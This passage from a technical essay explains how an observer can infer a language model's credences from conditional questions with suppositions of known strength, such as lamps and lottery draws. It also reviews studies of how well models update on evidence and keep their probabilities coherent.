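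Adding suppositions about temperature, cloud or season doesn't solve the problem, because each one introduces more unknown credences. The observer could measure those credences by comparing each claim with lottery draws, and calculate the model's credence in rain from them. If the model's credence in wind is 0.6, and its credence in rain is 0.9 given wind and 0.2 given no wind, its credence in rain should be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.62. But an observer with a lottery could compare rain with the draws directly, so the calculation is mainly useful for testing whether the model's credences are consistent with each other.

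Ordinary suppositions are better for finding out what a model treats as evidence. The first two answers above show that the model's credence in rain is at least as high given wind as given no wind, which no direct question about rain would reveal.

### Suppositions of known strength

The observer can avoid the extra unknowns by stating how strongly the supposition counts against rain. For example, a lamp might light up before 10% of rainy days and 30% of dry days. It is three times as likely to light up before a dry day as before a rainy one, so a lit lamp has a likelihood ratio of 3 against rain. The observer describes the lamp and asks, "Supposing the lamp is lit, will it rain or stay dry tomorrow?"

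If a lamp lights up before 10% of rainy days and 30% of dry days, a model with a credence of 0.80 in rain has a credence of 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08 in rain with the lamp lit, and 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 in dry weather with the lamp lit. It should still pick rain when told that the lamp is lit. If the lamp instead lights up before 50% of dry days, the credence in dry weather with the lamp lit rises to 0.10, and the model should pick dry weather.

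To find the general rule, let c be the credence in a claim P, and suppose that the evidence E has probability q if P is true and L × q if P is false. Then

Cr(P and E) = c × q

Cr(not-P and E) = (1 − c) × L × q.

The q cancels, so the model should pick P as long as c/(1 − c) is greater than L. In other words, P survives the supposition if the odds on P exceed the likelihood ratio against it. The choice switches at a credence of

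c = L/(1 + L).

This table shows what a model with a credence of 0.80 in rain, or odds of 4, should answer:

| Likelihood ratio against rain | Credence at which the choice switches | The model's credence in rain under the supposition | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | Rain |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Rain |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.57 | Rain |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Either |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.44 | Dry |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.31 | Dry |

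The model picks rain at a ratio of 3 and dry weather at a ratio of 5, so its credence in rain is between 0.75 and 0.83. Asking about ratios between 3 and 5 narrows this range, as lottery draws of different sizes do. For credences below 0.5, the evidence has to favour rain, so L is less than 1. A model with a credence of 0.20 should pick dry weather at L = 1/3 and rain at L = 1/5, which places its credence between 0.17 and 0.25.

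This design is a derivation from Horowitz's rule for guessing under a supposition, not a published finding about language models.

The idea of working out a prior credence from imagined evidence is much older, though. *The sceptical Bayes factor for the assessment of replication success* (2020) credits it to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1950 proposed running Bayes' theorem backwards. By the theorem, the odds on a hypothesis after some evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio in the hypothesis's favour. People usually start with the earlier odds and calculate the later ones, but Good pointed out that the theorem only requires the two to be consistent, so one can equally start with the later odds and calculate the earlier ones. This is useful because people are often surer of what would convince them than of how probable they thought something was at the start.

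Good called his method the Device of Imaginary Results. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (2021) describes his example of an extrasensory perception (ESP) experiment in which the subject guesses correctly 20 times in a row. Anyone whose prior odds on ESP were above 10⁻²⁰ should then think ESP more likely than not to exist. This figure fits guesses that each have a one-in-ten chance of being right by luck, such as guesses at a digit.

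We can turn the example into a series of forced choices by asking, for different values of n, "Supposing that the subject guessed n digits correctly, was it ESP or luck?" Someone who answers "luck" for five digits and "ESP" for six started with odds against ESP of between 100,000 and 1,000,000 to 1. Few people could state such a number confidently, and a yes/no question about ESP would show only that their credence was below one half.

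The example also shows how the method can go wrong. Most people who saw 20 correct guesses would suspect a trick. If trickery explains the result as well as ESP does, the result doesn't favor ESP over trickery, so someone who keeps answering "not ESP" may not have started with very low odds on ESP. *I need help*, a forum question about Good's device, therefore makes ESP and pure luck the only possibilities in the example.

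The likelihood ratio has to hold given everything else the guesser knows, which may include some of the same evidence. Suppose the lamp responds to air pressure, and the model's credence of 0.80 in rain already rests on a forecast that used air pressure. The lit lamp may be five times as common before dry days as before rainy ones in general, but only twice as common given this forecast. The model is then right to keep picking rain, since its odds of 4 exceed the ratio of 2. An observer who assumes a ratio of 5 would wrongly conclude that the model's credence is above 0.83.

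### What varying the strength reveals about noise

Suppositions of known strength can also help with noisy answers. If the response model for comparisons with known chances carries over, then

logit Pr(choosing P) = a + b × [logit(c) − ln L],

where a is the bias towards P and b is the sharpness. If a = 0, a model with a credence of 0.90 and a sharpness of 1 and a model with a credence of 0.63 and a sharpness of 4 both answer "yes" to a question about rain 90% of the time. Under a supposition with a likelihood ratio of 3 against rain, the first model should pick rain 75% of the time and the second only 10% of the time.

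The change in the logit gives the sharpness. In the second case, the logit falls from 2.20 to −2.20 when ln L rises from 0 to 1.10, so the sharpness is 4.40/1.10 = 4. But the change in the logit doesn't separate the bias from the credence. A model with a credence of 0.57, a sharpness of 4 and a bias of 1 would also pick rain 90% of the time without the supposition and 10% with it. The observer still has to reverse the order of the options to remove a preference for whichever comes first, and that wouldn't remove a preference for the answer "rain" itself.

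The conditional question does leave less room for a preference for known chances, because both of its options are about the weather.

Conditional questions could help distinguish two explanations for the model that switched to the lottery draw at 73 tickets for rain and 14 for no rain. It had either a credence of 0.80 and a preference for known chances, or an imprecise credence from 0.73 to 0.86. On the first explanation, it should switch from rain to dry weather at a likelihood ratio of 4. On the second, the rule that Builes and colleagues give for imprecise credences allows either answer at any ratio between about 2.7 and 6.1. A sharp switch near 4 would favour the first explanation, but not conclusively, because a model with an imprecise credence might follow a fixed rule when either answer is allowed, and that rule might happen to switch near 4.

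### Putting a lottery inside the supposition

The observer can avoid doubts about lamps and forecasts by building the evidence from a lottery. Again, someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets at random, and the draw has nothing to do with the weather. The observer asks:

"Suppose that either it will stay dry tomorrow, or it will rain and the number drawn will be 25 or lower. Will it rain or stay dry?"

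The supposition keeps every possibility in which the weather stays dry, but only a quarter of those in which it rains. If a model's credence in rain is 0.80, a quarter of that is 0.20, which equals its credence in dry weather, so the model may pick either. A model with a credence of 0.85 compares 0.2125 with 0.15 and picks rain. A model with a credence of 0.75 compares 0.1875 with 0.25 and picks dry weather. The question therefore tests whether the credence is above or below 0.80.

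With k tickets in place of 25, the likelihood ratio against rain is 100/k, and the choice switches at a credence of 100/(100 + k). Some examples are:

| Tickets that keep rain possible | Credence tested |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.67 |
| 33 | 0.75 |
| 25 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 11 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.99 |

At 100 tickets, the supposition rules nothing out, so the question is the same as asking directly. Near a credence of 0.80, each extra ticket changes the credence tested by about 0.006. To test credences below 0.5, the observer swaps the two outcomes and asks the model to suppose that either it will rain, or it will stay dry and the number will be k or lower.

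This also follows from Horowitz's rule, provided the guesser matches its credences to the stated chances and treats the draw as independent of the weather. Unlike the lamp, the lottery can't overlap with anything the guesser already knows about the weather.

Because conditional questions are equivalent to questions about conjunctions, the observer could also ask the model to choose between "it will rain and the number drawn will be 25 or lower" and "it will stay dry". This question is shorter and has the same switch point. Its drawback is that both options are false if it rains and the number is above 25, whereas exactly one is true under the conditional question's supposition.

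A model might misread the supposition as something an informant has told it, in which case the informant's reason for saying it matters. Someone who knew that it would stay dry would probably say so without mentioning a ticket, so a listener might take the statement as a strong hint of rain. Horowitz's rule concerns only the supposition that the statement is true. The observer can rule out the hint by describing a machine with a lamp that lights up if it is going to stay dry. If it is going to rain, the lamp lights up only if the number drawn is 25 or lower. "Suppose the lamp is lit" then has a likelihood ratio of exactly 4 against rain.

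### Questions with more than two options

Conditional questions are especially useful for multiple-choice tests, where the first choice reveals little about the other options. Suppose a model's credences in options A, B, C and D are 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. Asked directly, it picks A. Asked "Supposing it is not A, which is it?", it should pick B, because its credences on that supposition are 0.50 for B, 0.30 for C and 0.20 for D. If asked to suppose that the answer is neither A nor B, it should pick C.

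These three answers rank all four options, but many sets of credences share this ranking. The credence in A can still be anything from 0.25 to 1, B from 0 to 0.50, C from 0 to 0.33 and D from 0 to 0.25. If every way of dividing credence among the options was equally likely beforehand, the observer's best estimates are now 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. The estimate for A was already 0.52 after the first answer, because under that prior the order of the losing options provides no information about how far ahead the winner is.

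The question "Supposing it is A or B, which is it?" adds nothing to the ranking, since a model that ranks A above B will pick A. But with a lottery in the supposition, it can reveal the ratio between the two credences:

"Suppose that either the answer is B, or the answer is A and the number drawn will be k or lower. Is the answer A or B?"

The model should pick A if 0.50 × k/100 is greater than 0.25, which means that k is above 50. A switch point of 50 tickets shows that its credence in B is half its credence in A. The observer can do the same for the other neighbouring pairs:

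| Pair | Switch point | Ratio of the credences |
|---|---|---|
| B to A | 50 tickets | 0.50 |
| C to B | 60 tickets | 0.60 |
| D to C | between 66 and 67 tickets | about 0.67 |

If A gets a provisional value of 1, then B is 0.50, C is 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30, and D is 0.30 × 0.67, or about 0.20. These add up to 2, so dividing each by 2 gives credences of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. Provided that the credences add up to 1, a question with m options needs m − 1 ratios, so four options need three.

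A fourth ratio can test the result. When the observer compares D with A directly, the model should switch at 20 tickets, because 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.67 is about 0.20. If it switches at 35, no single set of credences fits all its answers exactly.

Comparing every option with A also keeps errors from building up. Suppose a bias makes every measured ratio 10% too high. In the chain from A to B to C to D, the error compounds, and the estimate for D is 0.122 instead of 0.10. If the observer compares B, C and D with A separately, the estimate is 0.105.

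The ratios don't depend on whether the list contains the right answer, but the final step does. If the model has a credence of 0.20 that none of the four is right, its credences in the listed options add up to 0.80, and the method overestimates them all. Including "none of these" as a fifth option fixes this. The method also works for open questions if the observer collects the answers that a model gives over many samples, adds "something else" as an option, and measures the ratios between the credences.

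When two options are both improbable, a supposition can sometimes reveal a difference in credence that a direct question would not. Builes and colleagues consider a choice between "It will snow in New York in September" and "It will snow in New York in July". Someone forced to choose will pick September. But if they can decline to answer and are penalized for a false guess, they will probably decline, since both claims are almost certainly false. Builes and colleagues conclude that once guessers can abstain, many different sets of credences lead to the same guesses, so the credences can no longer be inferred from the guesses.

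If a true guess earns a point and a false one loses a point, abstaining is best whenever the credence is below 0.5. A person with a credence of 1 in 1,000 in September snow and 1 in 10,000 in July snow will therefore abstain from the direct question. But if they are asked to suppose that it snows in exactly one of the two months, their credence in September is about 0.91, and they should answer. When exactly one of two options must be true, the more likely one always has a conditional credence of at least 0.5. A high enough penalty would still make them abstain, so the forced choice remains safer. The supposition is a useful substitute when a chatbot says that it doesn't know despite being told to choose.

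### Comparing claims under different suppositions

The two options can also have different suppositions, as in "Which is more likely, rain supposing it is windy, or a late train supposing there is a strike?" Ibeling and colleagues trace the study of such comparisons to the mathematician Bernard Koopman. In 1940, he described judgments that one thing is more likely than another as an expression of "the primordial intuition of probability", and thought that numbers could be derived from them only under special conditions.

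These comparisons provide a different kind of information. By the ratio formula, A given E is more likely than B given F if

Cr(A and E)/Cr(E) > Cr(B and F)/Cr(F).

Multiplying both sides by the two denominators gives

Cr(A and E) × Cr(F) > Cr(B and F) × Cr(E).

If the conditions E and F are the same, their credences cancel, and the answer shows only which of two conjunctions has the higher credence. Otherwise, the answer shows which of two products of credences is larger, which a choice between two unconditional claims cannot generally show.

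Ibeling and colleagues give an example of what this adds. In terms of the weather, suppose two models have these credences:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and rain | 23/36 | 27/36 |
| Wind only | 6/36 | 4/36 |
| Rain only | 6/36 | 4/36 |
| Neither | 1/36 | 1/36 |

The two models rank every claim about wind and rain in the same order, so no unconditional comparison of these claims can distinguish them. A conditional question that compares two claims under the same supposition can't either, because it is equivalent to one of those comparisons. But the first model treats wind as slight evidence against rain, with its credence in rain falling from 29/36 (0.806) to 23/29 (0.793) given wind, while the second model's credence rises from 0.861 to 0.871. Asking whether rain is more likely with or without the supposition of wind would therefore distinguish them.

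A comparison across suppositions requires a judgment about probabilities rather than a guess in Horowitz's sense, because her rule covers only options that share a supposition. Letting the model choose between "rain, if it is windy" and "dry, if it isn't windy", and counting the guess only if its own condition is met, would make the comparison a guess but can reward the wrong choice. Suppose the model has a credence of 0.4 in wind, 0.75 in rain given wind, and 0.6 in dry weather given no wind. The first option gives a 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 chance of a true guess that counts, and the second gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A model that maximizes its expected number of true guesses will pick the second, although that option has the lower conditional credence.

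A lottery can replace the comparison with two proper guesses. The observer first asks the model to choose between rain and a draw with 80 winning tickets out of 100, then asks the same question supposing that it is windy. Wind doesn't affect the draw, so the chance of winning stays at 0.80. The first model in the table picks rain without the supposition, because its credence in rain is 0.806, and the draw with the supposition, because its credence in rain given wind is 0.793. These two choices show that it considers rain less likely given wind. To show that the second model considers rain more likely given wind, the observer needs a finer lottery, such as one with 865 winning tickets out of 1,000.

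Comparisons across suppositions can also narrow a credence without a lottery. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether it will rain and the train will be late. Its credence in both together is at least 0.5, so its credence in rain is also at least 0.5. Next, the observer asks which is more likely: that it will rain, or that the train will be late supposing it rains. If the model picks rain, then

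Cr(rain) ≥ Cr(rain and late)/Cr(rain),

so the square of its credence in rain is at least its credence in both, which is at least 0.5. Its credence in rain must therefore be at least √0.5, or about 0.71. If it had given the opposite answer to both questions, its credence in rain would be at most 0.71. The example adapts one from Ibeling and colleagues, in which both comparisons are exact ties and the credence has to be exactly 1/√2. They point out that unconditional comparisons can never force an irrational number in this way.

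The observer should still ask which claims are more likely overall. Ibeling and colleagues describe two sets of credences that agree on whether any claim raises the probability of any other. In the first set, one claim has a credence of 4/9 and another has 6/9. In the second, these values are swapped. So an observer who asked only whether one claim supports another couldn't tell which of these two claims the guesser finds more likely.

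Builes and colleagues include conditional comparisons among the judgments that determine a person's credences. One of their examples compares a claim given Q with the same claim given not-Q, but their formal definition mentions only comparisons of two claims under the same supposition. If a guesser obeys the ratio formula, these same-supposition comparisons add nothing to unconditional comparisons of conjunctions, so exact credences still require a superfine ranking.

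Comparisons across suppositions are also harder to analyse. Each unconditional comparison means that one sum of probabilities is at least as great as another, so finding credences that fit a list of answers means solving linear inequalities. Comparisons across suppositions involve products of probabilities, which make the inequalities quadratic. Ibeling and colleagues show that checking whether any credences fit such a list then belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder. The extra difficulty matters little for a few claims about the weather, but could matter for hundreds of related claims.

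It is also unclear which rules such comparisons must satisfy for some set of credences to fit them. Zoltan Domotor gave the standard answer for a finite set of possibilities in 1969, but Ibeling and colleagues found a step in his proof that seems to need further justification, and they leave the question open. An observer can still test a particular list of answers by searching for credences that fit it.

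Even a complete set of these comparisons may not determine the credences. Suppose one model has credences of 0.65 in sun, 0.20 in cloud and 0.15 in rain, and another has 0.69, 0.19 and 0.12. Ibeling and colleagues checked every conditional comparison that can be made among the three kinds of weather and found that each comes out the same for both sets of numbers, so the two models would give an observer the same answers. But if the choice is between sun and a draw with 67 winning tickets out of 100, the first model should pick the draw and the second should pick sun.

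## Whether language models answer conditional questions from their credences

An observer who recovers a credence from conditional questions assumes that the model gives each supposition the correct weight. A model that gives a supposition too much or too little weight will switch answers at the wrong point. Most tests of this assumption have asked models for ratings or probabilities instead of forced choices, so they provide only indirect evidence about conditional questions.

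### Suppositions and "if" sentences

"Supposing it is windy tomorrow, will it rain?" is a question about rain. "Is it true that if it is windy tomorrow, it will rain?" looks like the same question, but it is about whether a conditional sentence is true, and philosophers disagree about what would make it true.

On the truth-functional account, "if A, B" is false when A is true and B is false, and true otherwise. So the sentence about wind and rain is true whenever it isn't windy. If a model's credence in wind is 0.1 and its credence in rain given wind is 0.3, its credence in the sentence should be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93. On this account, a truth-seeking model should answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second.

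Edgington (1986), in *Do Conditionals Have Truth Conditions?*, finds the truth-functional account of conditionals implausible. On that account, someone who is 90% sure that the Labour Party will lose an election has to be at least 90% sure of every sentence that begins "If Labour wins". She argues that people judge "if A, B" by supposing A and considering how likely B is, so their confidence in the sentence is their conditional credence in B given A. For example, the probability that a fair die lands on six if it lands on an even number is 1/3 on her account and 2/3 on the truth-functional one.

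No proposition has a probability that always equals the conditional probability of B given A. Edgington credits David Lewis with the first proof of this, in 1976, and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker with the proposal that "if A, B" expresses such a proposition. To see why none exists, suppose a proposition's probability always equalled the probability that the die landed on six given that it landed on an even number. If you learned that the die had landed on six, your credence in the proposition would become 1, and if you learned that it hadn't, 0. Your credence before you looked would therefore have to be 1 × 1/6 + 0 × 5/6 = 1/6, but the conditional probability is 1/3.

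Lewis gave up the link between the two probabilities and defended the truth-functional account. Edgington, following Ernest Adams, keeps the link and denies that conditionals state facts. Lewis objected that this view does not explain longer sentences that contain conditionals. Edgington replies that Lewis's account handles these sentences badly. It implies that anyone who rejects "If the Conservatives lose, Thatcher will resign" must accept "If the Conservatives win, Thatcher will resign".

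An observer can avoid this dispute by stating the supposition first and then asking a plain question about rain. The options are then ordinary claims, and Horowitz's rule applies to them. A "yes" to the "if" sentence is harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on which account the model's answers fit.

A subjunctive wording changes the question again. Edgington's example is a carpet that she takes to be some colour other than red. She can say that if it had been red, it would have matched the curtains, but that if it *is* red, she must be colour-blind or deluded. Similarly, "If the lamp had been lit, would it have rained?" may lead a model to assume that the lamp was dark, instead of treating a lit lamp as evidence about whether it rained.

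Current models can usually tell observing something from imposing it when the wording is explicit. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gave seven models tables of data, such as how many batteries from two production lines kept their capacity after slow or fast charging. It then asked how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if it were charged slowly regardless of its production line. In 68 of 70 cases, the model's answer to such a question almost exactly matched the one implied by its other answers. In one of the two exceptions, DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 0.6735, the share of slowly charged batteries that had kept their capacity. The right answer was 0.605, because technicians had used slow charging mostly on the line where it worked better.

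The options can also convey information through what they take for granted. People who hear "If John flies to London, his sister will pick him up" usually conclude that John has a sister. In *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared how 120 people and four models, including GPT-5, judged what such sentences take for granted. They found that the models varied in how closely they matched people. So "Supposing it is windy, will the storm arrive by noon?", which takes a storm for granted, may raise one model's credence in a storm more than another's.

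### Probability and relevance

Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025), in *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, compared how two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, all from 2024, respond to suppositions and to "if" sentences. They used 144 sentences about 12 everyday situations, taken from an earlier study of people. In one situation, Nicole has sensitive skin and wants a suntan. The first half of a sentence may support the second ("If Nicole sunbathes on the beach, then she will get sunburned"), count against it ("then her skin will continue to be pale"), or be irrelevant to it, as in the sentence that says Nicole will get sunburned if she knows what a computer is.

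The models gave three ratings from 0 to 100. They rated how probable the outcome was after a separate supposition ("Suppose Nicole sunbathes on the beach"), how probable the whole "if" sentence was, and how acceptable it was. If models judged "if" sentences as Edgington thinks people do, the second rating would equal the first. Orth and colleagues used the first rating to predict the other two, with these results for models that saw no example answers:

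| Model | Rise in rating per point of conditional probability | Supporting compared with irrelevant | Opposing compared with irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | +30 | +10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.65 | +1 | +7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.38 | +26 | +6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.21 | +30 | +20 |

Conditional probability affected every model's ratings, and relevance affected those of every model except the larger Llama. With conditional probability held constant, Qwen 2.5 72B rated a sentence about 30 points higher when its first half supported its second than when the first half was irrelevant. When given three example answers, the larger Llama also responded to relevance, rating sentences with a supporting first half 19 points above those with an irrelevant one. When prompts included no examples, asking about probability rather than acceptability shifted the models' average ratings by only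 3 to 6 points.

This matters for suppositions that involve a lottery. A model with a credence of 0.80 in rain might answer "no" to "Is it true that if the number drawn is 25 or lower, it will rain?" only because the draw is irrelevant to the weather. Separating the supposition from the question should reduce this risk. But Orth and colleagues used the ratings after "Suppose" as their measure of conditional probability, so their results don't show that those ratings were right.

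### How far evidence moves a model

A supposition of known strength should change a model's log odds by the log likelihood ratio. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested whether evidence has this effect in base models of up to about 15 billion parameters. One item compares William Shakespeare with Jane Austen as completions of "My favourite author is", with the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." as evidence. They used each model's token probabilities to calculate how much more probable this sentence was after one author than after the other, and how much it changed the odds between the authors.

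The actual and expected changes went in the same direction in 64% to 76% of cases for the listed models. But the actual change grew by only 0.30 to 0.48 for each unit of expected change, compared with 1 for a perfectly consistent model. Larger models were mostly closer to 1. For Llama 3.1 8B the figure was 0.457, so a likelihood ratio of 4 moved its answers roughly as much as a ratio of 4^0.457, or 1.9, would move those of a perfectly consistent model.

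Some of this apparent caution may come from the measurement. If the likelihood ratios calculated from token probabilities are noisy, the slope of a fitted line falls below 1 even for a model that updates perfectly. Imran and colleagues also point out that their evidence sentences were much less probable than the authors' names, which may contribute.

Other experiments found the opposite error. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that advice against a model's answer moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it would move an ideal Bayesian's. Advice that supported the answer moved it 1.095 times as far, which is close to ideal. The size of the error may therefore depend on whether the evidence supports or opposes the answer. Conditional questions that test high credences always ask the model to suppose evidence against the claim, the kind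 this model overweighted.

In *AutoDiscovery* (2025), evidence seems to have erased a model's prior belief. The model strongly believed a hypothesis, and the experimenters then gave it 25 facts supporting the hypothesis and 25 against. Its credence dropped to 0.51, whereas formally combining its prior with its reading of the evidence gave 0.74. Irrelevant text can also lower a model's confidence. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5-turbo science questions with passages that belonged to other questions, and its average stated confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Passages from a completely different field lowered it less.

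The order of the evidence should make no difference either. In simulated trials, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that conviction rates dropped sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, even when the prompt told the models to update as Bayesians. An observer who needs a strong supposition should therefore use one strong piece of evidence instead of several weaker ones.

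One can also check whether a model's updating is consistent with the probabilities it states. *BASIL* (2025) asks the model separately for the prior probability of a claim, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, the probability of the evidence if the claim is false, and the probability of the claim given the evidence. By Bayes' theorem, the first three determine what the fourth should be.

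The evidence in such a test mustn't be so strong that it determines the answer whatever the prior. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and a Claude model came close to the answers implied by their own numbers. But 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, meaning that the model gave the evidence zero probability under one of the two hypotheses. A correct answer in those cases doesn't show that the model used its prior.

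Reasoning seems to help a great deal. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models generally violated Bayes' rule when they updated on evidence in a prompt, but did far better when they could reason and run code. A model that reasons is more likely to apply the supposition correctly, but it may settle on a number for its prior while reasoning, and its answer then reflects that number instead of whatever credence it had before.

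### Whether the probabilities fit together

Models can also fail before any updating if their probabilities for single and combined claims are inconsistent. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models of that time often broke the rules of probability in systematic ways that resembled human errors.

Potash ran a harder test on seven models from 2026. He checked whether their answers obeyed the law of total probability, which links a single credence to conditional ones. In one of his items, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from past reports how careful each source is. One source, the Gazette, reports that the plant will stay open. The correct probability that the Gazette is careful is 0.258. The plant's chance of closing is 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if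 it is careless, so overall it is

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer with the one its other answers implied. He worded the suppositions as "Suppose you additionally learn, from a completely reliable check, the following". He measured the gap in logits, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near a probability of one half.

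A gap can mean that the model's answers vary with the wording, or that its judgments really conflict. To separate the two, he asked some questions in three wordings and estimated how much of the gap persisted across them:

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
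| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

(The persistent gap comes from fewer questions and gives large errors more weight, so it can exceed the average gap. For Opus, Grok and GLM, the data are compatible with no persistent gap at all.)

The two best models were coherent to within about two percentage points on average. Haiku's persistent gap is large enough to turn a credence of 0.80 into 0.74 or 0.85. Asking again wouldn't remove such an error. A fixed correction wouldn't either, because the gaps mostly differed in size and direction from item to item. Longer reasoning wasn't associated with greater coherence, either between models or when the same model reasoned longer about one wording of a question than another. This is compatible with Filbry and colleagues' finding, since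 all of Potash's models reasoned to some extent.

Most of the problems came from items that described the evidence in words such as "usually", or that required the model to combine several linked claims. Items in the simpler families that stated every number had average gaps of at most 0.055. A conditional question about rain and a lamp falls between these cases, because the observer states the likelihood ratio but the model must use its own credence in rain. Potash didn't test that combination.

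When a model's direct answers differed widely from the ones implied by its other answers, Gemini's direct answers were further from the truth than the implied ones, while Haiku's and DeepSeek's were closer. An observer who gets different credences from a direct method and a conditional one therefore can't assume in advance which to trust.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) looked for conditional credences inside 12 open models. They trained probes on the models' internal activity to detect whether a model treated a statement as true, false or neither, then applied the probes to sentences of the form "Given x, P". A belief counted as stable if the model still held it given most of the other statements it didn't reject. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs moved more on average than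 equally strong but more stable ones when a user kept challenging them. So the probe readings for "given" sentences carry some information about behaviour that the readings for single statements don't.

Dies and colleagues also found their numbers close to coherent, but by the rules of a three-valued logic instead of the ratio formula. Under those rules, the support for P given x can never exceed the support for P alone. Wind can therefore never raise this measure for rain, although the credence in rain given wind should often be higher than the credence in rain alone. The result doesn't show whether a model would switch its answer from rain to dry weather at the right likelihood ratio.

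### What each failure does to a recovered credence

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.80 in rain, or odds of 4, but treats a stated likelihood ratio of L as L^w. If w is 1, it conditions correctly. If w is below 1, it gives the supposition too little weight, and if w is above 1, too much. It picks rain as long as 4 is greater than L^w, so it switches at

L = 4^(1/w).

An observer who assumes that w = 1 then infers a credence of L/(1 + L), as for any switch point:

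| What the model does | Stated ratio at which it switches | Credence it appears to have |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the supposition the right weight (w = 1) | 4 | 0.80 |
| Gives it half the right weight (w = 0.5) | 16 | 0.94 |
| Gives it the weight measured in Llama 3.1 8B (w = 0.457) | 21 | 0.95 |
| Ignores it (w = 0) | Never | Close to 1 |
| Gives it double the right weight (w = 2) | 2 | 0.67 |
| Forgets its own prior and follows the evidence | 1 | 0.50 |

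With w = 0.5, for example, the model treats a stated ratio of 4 as 2, so the ratio must reach 16 to cancel the model's odds.

Some natural checks can't detect a wrong weight. One is whether the credences add up to 1. The model with w = 0.5 passes, because it appears to have a credence of 0.94 in rain and, by the same method, 0.06 in dry weather. Another is whether two independent lamps with a ratio of 2 each have the same effect as one lamp with a ratio of 4. The model passes this too, because 2^w × 2^w = 4^w.

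Noisy answers don't reveal the weight either. With w added, the response model becomes

logit Pr(choosing rain) = a + b × [logit(c) − w ln L].

If there is no bias, a model with a credence of 0.80, a sharpness of 4 and a weight of 0.5 picks rain just as often, at every ratio, as a model with a credence of 0.94, a sharpness of 2 and a weight of 1.

To estimate w, the observer needs a claim for which the model's credence is already known, such as a win in a draw where 80 of 100 tickets win. The observer pairs the draw with a lamp that lights up more often after losing draws. If the model switches at a ratio of 16 instead of 4, then w = ln 4/ln 16 = 0.5. If it also switches at 16 for rain, the observer can infer odds of 16^0.5 = 4 and recover the credence of 0.80. This only works if the model gives suppositions the same weight in both cases. Potash's results are a reason to doubt that it does,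 since models were much more coherent when the prompt stated every number, as it does for the draw but not for rain.

The observer can also check the result by comparing rain directly with lottery draws. If that method gives 0.80 and the conditional questions give 0.94, at least one of the figures is wrong. Another check is to turn the supposition into a conjunction, which shouldn't change the switch point. But models may misjudge conjunctions too. In Potash's experiment, Haiku tended to give combined claims higher probabilities than its other answers implied, and Gemini tended to give them lower ones.

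A model that ignores the supposition completely picks rain at every ratio, so an observer who stops at a ratio of 100 will conclude that its credence is above 0.99. This failure is easier to detect, because the observer can include a question such as "Suppose it stays dry tomorrow. Will it rain?", to which "yes" can't be right. If the model ignores the supposition in only 30% of conversations and otherwise answers without noise, the frequency of "rain" drops from 100% to 30% at a ratio of 4 and stays there. The switch point is still correct, but a fitted curve that has to fall to zero would overestimate it.

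A model may also reject a supposition because it knows the supposition is false. If the prompt has already said that the lamp is dark, "Suppose the lamp is lit" puts the model in the same position as Edgington with her carpet. The model might reasonably conclude that the lamp is faulty, in which case the light is no evidence about the weather. It would then pick rain at every ratio, and its credence would again appear close to 1. If it objected to the question and chose at random when pressed, it would pick rain half the time at every ratio, and the observer would learn nothing about its credence.

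There is some evidence that models resist claims that conflict with what they know. When Kim and colleagues replaced every sentence of a helpful science passage with a conflicting one, GPT-4o still got 67.5% of the questions right, compared with 73% without any passage. But they presented the passage as evidence, and a model might accept the same sentences more readily if asked to suppose them.

Rejection is especially misleading if it begins only when the evidence becomes implausibly strong. Suppose the model with a credence of 0.80 accepts likelihood ratios up to 10 and disregards anything higher. It picks rain below 4, dry weather between 4 and 10, and rain again above 10. An observer who starts at a ratio of 50 sees "rain", then tries only higher ratios and concludes that the credence is above 0.98. Starting with weak suppositions and gradually strengthening them would reveal both switches.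 Choosing suppositions that the model has no reason to think false, such as the result of a draw that hasn't happened yet, also helps.

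## Choices with stated costs and bets

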